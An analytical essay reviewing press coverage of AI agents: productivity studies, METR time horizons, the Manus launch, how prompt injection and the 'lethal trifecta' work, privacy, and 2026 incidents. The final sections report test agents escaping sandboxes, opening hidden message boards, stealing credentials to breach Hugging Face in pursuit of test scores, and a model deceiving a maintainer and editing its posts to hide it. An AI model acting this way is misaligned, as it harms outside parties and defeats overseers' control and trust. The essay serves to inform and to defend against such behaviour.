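Agents write a lot of code. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers approved it. At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted changes a week that contain no human-written code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), which collects these figures, also cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics firm Faros AI. Individual developers' output rose, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all rose several times faster. Counting lines or changes therefore overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the work of checking them.

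METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the effect directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for each one they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

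This is good evidence against trusting people's own estimates, including those in the surveys that newspapers often quote. It's much weaker evidence about AI in general, because these developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged 1.1 million lines, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. Many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. The trial therefore lacked the tasks on which AI would save the most time, and METR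 thinks the true speedup was probably larger. It also thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Besides human programmers' speed with AI, METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert would take. An agent with a five-hour horizon may therefore work for far less than five hours.

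The figures below come from METR (2026), apart from the last, which is from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
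| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The Economist expected GPT-4o to fail at planning the trip to Berlin. METR's tasks involve software rather than travel, but GPT-4o's five-minute horizon on them suggests the paper's judgment was sound. Such a judgment soon goes out of date, however, because the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that forecast much too conservative.

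The trend is more reliable than any single number in the table. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the agents' successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

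Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon measured at a 50% success rate is also a modest standard for anyone who wants to delegate work without supervising it.

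In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are increasingly hard to measure. The new tasks also show a gap between work that a computer can check and work that takes judgment. Models kept improving quickly at the first, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but lagged at the second. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR had them design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

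## What dangers did the paper see, and what remedies did it propose?

In March 2025 Monica, a Chinese startup, released Manus and described it as the first general AI agent. Users could ask Manus to build a network of social-media accounts or book hotels for a conference, and it would write a plan, open a browser and attempt the task. The Economist found it disappointing, with frustrating delays and endless loops, but still published a leader about it because of what it implied about safety.

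The leader noted that the big American laboratories tended to hold new systems back while they tested them. OpenAI waited nine months before fully releasing GPT-2 in 2019, and Google kept its LaMDA chatbot in-house for more than two years. Manus showed that any company with off-the-shelf parts and enough appetite for risk could release a system without waiting. Competition would then force the big laboratories to hurry too, so safety could no longer depend on their tests before release. Regulators and companies would have to monitor systems already in use, respond quickly to harm and, if necessary, shut down the ones that misbehave.

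### Did Manus end the laboratories' caution?

The claim about off-the-shelf parts was right. Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, a newsletter essay from the week after the launch, reports that Manus combined Anthropic's Claude with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Manus still did better than Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator on the two tasks its author tried. Two tasks are weak evidence of quality, but they suggest that a small company could roughly keep up. The big laboratories still had some control over Manus, because Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and could cut off a customer's access to it, which nobody can do with a model whose weights are free to download.

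The leader was less accurate about which agents had been released. The Economist wrote that Monica had "fully unleashed" Manus, while Anthropic and Google had demonstrated computer use without releasing it widely. Monica had given access only to a select group, many of them influencers. Developers had been able to use Anthropic's version since October 2024, and any American could get Operator, which the leader didn't mention, for $200 a month. An ordinary American therefore had a much better chance of using Operator than Manus, though the meaning of "widely" is open to argument.

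Competition has not stopped AI companies from being cautious either. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 over fears that hackers would use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the company froze changes for about a month to the practice tasks it uses to train models. It flagged more than 10% of those tasks as faulty and put them back only after repairing them. But the freeze also supports the leader's argument, because Anthropic imposed it after producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them.

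On the remedy, Hyperdimensional agreed with the leader that only real use reveals how agents fail. Monitoring does catch misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations, from scams to surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company did this monitoring itself, rather than a regulator.

The case for testing first is that some mistakes are hard to reverse. A company can switch off a service but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and a rapid response comes too late for a dangerous model's first victim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that companies test before release because they don't yet know what a model can do. The leader never proposed dropping such tests, but it didn't explain who would make a hurried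 company run them. That was still unclear in September 2026, when the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a British MP's complaint about it.

### How does prompt injection work?

The Manus leader contained little about how an agent would do damage. The Economist described one way in September 2025, in the Science & technology report "Why AI systems might never be secure". A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Can AI Ever Be Secure?*, quotes the report's main passages.

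An LLM receives one long string of text and continues it. The string contains both the user's request and any web page or email the user wants the model to read, and nothing in it reliably marks which text is an instruction and which is only material to read. This makes possible an attack called prompt injection, in which the model treats text in that material as a command. For example, if a traveler asks an agent to summarize a hotel's website, and the site includes a line in tiny print asking for every summary to end with a limerick, the agent may well add one.

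Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately. LLMs have no separate slot for data. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, from Asimov's Addendum, quotes a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix. Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, calls the problem unsolvable and says it gets worse when models have tools and act independently.

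A limerick does no harm. Theft becomes possible when an agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta:

- Untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, lets an attacker get a command in.
- Private data gives the attacker something worth taking.
- A channel to the outside world carries it out.

Removing an agent's exposure to outsiders' content, its access to private data or its ability to send messages stops the theft, even if the model still obeys planted commands. An agent that reads strangers' emails and company secrets but can't send anything may obey a planted command, but it can't pass the secrets on. If it can send messages but has no private data, it has nothing to leak. If it reads only files that its owner wrote, an attacker has no way to plant a command.

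Removing the channel is harder than it sounds, because even opening a web page sends an address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain data. The trifecta also covers only theft. Participants in a discussion of browser agents, minuted by W3C (2025), the web's main standards body, pointed out that a planted command can also do harm by making the agent change something. For example, it could make an agent delete files without sending them anywhere.

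Software companies were meanwhile adding all three ingredients to their products. The world this wiki, which summarizes the paper's articles, mentions new agents in the note-taking app Notion that could read documents, search databases and visit websites. It also says that Microsoft quietly fixed a trifecta in its Copilot chatbot in June 2025, before anyone exploited it. Willison, whom the article quotes, called it the clearest explanation of the problem in a mainstream publication in a post with the same title, *Why AI systems might never be secure*. He told the paper that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way, and worried that people might not take the risk seriously until somebody did.

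### Can engineers build AI like a Victorian bridge?

Days later The Economist ran a leader on what to do. The Nightly reprinted it under the title *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'*. In the print headline, as shown in the copy Bouma posted, The Economist told AI coders to start "thinking like mechanical engineers".

The Economist argued in a leader that AI engineers should accept some rate of failure and add safety margins, as Victorian engineers did. Those engineers built bridges much stronger than their calculations required because iron was often worse than the supplier promised. Programmers usually treat a security hole as an error, fix it, and expect it to stay fixed. The Economist said this approach doesn't suit LLMs because they pick at random from likely responses, so more training and better instructions make a bad response rarer but can't rule it out.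 Engineers might use a more powerful model than the job needs, because it is harder to trick, or limit how many queries the system accepts from outside. If a system must have access to secrets, they should give it access to only some of them.

In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison wrote that he liked this piece "a lot less". He agreed that software built on LLMs resembles physical engineering in general, but not in security, where "99% is a failing grade". Attackers deliberately look for the weakest point in a system, unlike a heavy truck crossing a bridge.

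If a planted command works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^500). A stronger model that cuts the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to 39%, but 5,000 attempts bring it back to 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, which probably makes things worse, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it on everyone else with the same model.

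The leader's other proposals hold up better. A limit of 20 attempts would keep the attacker's chances at about 18% with the weaker model and 2% with the stronger one, so combining the limit with the stronger model protects much better than the stronger model alone. The combination still isn't enough to protect a bank. Keeping most secrets away from the system works however clever the attacker is, because it limits what a successful attack can take. This is close to Willison's advice to remove one element of the trifecta, and the leader warned that giving an LLM all three meant trouble was "sure to follow". Its mistake was to present bridge-building as the main answer. Margins protect well against accidents, but against attackers they are useful only on top of a hard limit on what the agent can reach.

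### Can the user keep watch?

The December 2025 report on a web for agents, *The next version of the web will be built for machines, not humans*, was more practical. It suggested restricting agents to trusted services, which removes most untrusted content, and giving some of them "read-only" powers, so that they can fetch data but not send or change it. Read-only access also prevents agents from deleting files. Other agents might need a person's confirmation before acting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to give an agent the least access its job requires, run it in an isolated environment and monitor it for odd behavior.

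Human confirmation is the weakest of these remedies. It suits a flight booking, where the traveler has one price and one date to check. But the same article describes agents that scan thousands of pages in seconds, many never shown on a screen. Nobody can supervise that, and a person who has to approve every click will soon approve without reading. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* criticizes AI companies for leaving supervision to users anyway, and quotes Anthropic's advice to monitor Claude and stop it if it does something unexpected with data.

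In a September 2025 guest essay for By Invitation, "AI agents are coming for your privacy", Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that agents can threaten privacy even without an attacker or a mistake. Whittaker accused operating-system makers of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy by building agents into their platforms, according to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*.

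Whittaker had explained the reasoning that July in an interview with Kenneth Cukier of The Economist, which Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025) transcribes. To arrange dinner with friends, an agent needs the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but each phone has to decrypt them for its owner to read, and an agent with deep enough access can then read them too. The messages are no longer private, even though nobody has broken the encryption. Such an agent also has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

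Cukier offered an obvious reply: people could keep Signal out of it and let agents handle everything else. Whittaker wants something similar, a way for developers to exclude agents from their apps, and told Cukier that the concern was mainly with how companies build agents. That is a milder position than the essay's title suggests. An opt-out would help, but only if the operating system respects it on every phone in the conversation. In a group chat of ten people, one member's agent can expose all ten. (So can one member's screenshots, but those take a deliberate decision each time.)

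Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sees deep access as the appeal. The Next Web reports that he predicted Copilot could do a family's Christmas shopping by listening in on its group chats. Whittaker replied in June 2026 that for Signal this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor". Neither disputes that the agent would need to read the chats, but they disagree about whether help with the shopping justifies it.

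### Did the agents lie, cheat and steal?

By August 2026 The Economist was writing about agents that caused trouble on their own. A business column, which The Nightly reprinted as *AI agents lie, cheat and steal*, compared AI to the Wild West. It predicted good business for companies that protect customers from agents or keep agents under control, which it likened to sellers of barbed wire. Shares in Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the two biggest cybersecurity firms, had roughly doubled that year. The column said that agents had stolen credentials, created fake identities, set up secret chatrooms and covered their tracks, all of which happened, though in different incidents.

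OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test in which the chatrooms arose. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents could install software from a shared internal server. During training in May, some began using the server as a message board by leaving files there for one another. They also found ways to reach the internet through it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage, which erased the board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

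The agents then looked for answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found 14 login credentials exposed online and shared them, and within days agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July.

The agents did all this for a test score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the flag by cheating, but some had read the test's published code and reasoned that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

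The column was therefore right about cheating and stealing, but wrong that agents form posses "to do harm to people", since these agents were seeking answers. Some refused to join in, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical. We won't." The columnist could at least have known about the message board, which OpenAI had revealed at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

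AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that lied. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

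Anthropic's own incidents are harder to interpret. On 30 July the company said it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems. It had told Claude there was no internet access, but a testing partner's setup had left the connection open. In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (roughly, of the model's values), because Claude mistook the real internet for part of the exercise.

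In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with added clues that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe.

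Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together, and the column does this too. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open, and AISI had put its agents online on purpose. All of them ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

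That weakens the column's claim that such episodes put customers off. The column cites an executive at GoDaddy, "a firm trying to help bring order to the chaos", and Cyera, a startup that says mistrust has stalled the adoption of AI and sells a remedy for that mistrust. The column's other examples were simple mistakes, such as a chart of top tennis players' incomes that left out Carlos Alcaraz. Businesses have good reason to worry about such mistakes, but restricting agents won't fix them.

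The earlier coverage had hinted that agents could cause harm without an attacker. The Manus leader said that an agent free to choose its own methods might do more harm, and the December report said that agents can make mistakes and then "fabricate explanations", which fairly describes Mythos 5. But the paper's detailed remedies were for planted commands. The leader also expected the risk to come from upstarts that released agents too soon, whereas in 2026 it came from the most careful companies, during tests meant to make a release safe.

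OpenAI had tried one of the remedies, removing the part of the trifecta that gave its agents a channel to the outside world, but the agents restored it. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorized it, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This closely resembles prompt injection, except that the command came from a fellow agent. OpenAI now trains its models to distrust such instructions.

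The Manus editorial's advice to watch systems in use has held up best, provided it also covers systems being tested in the laboratory. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.
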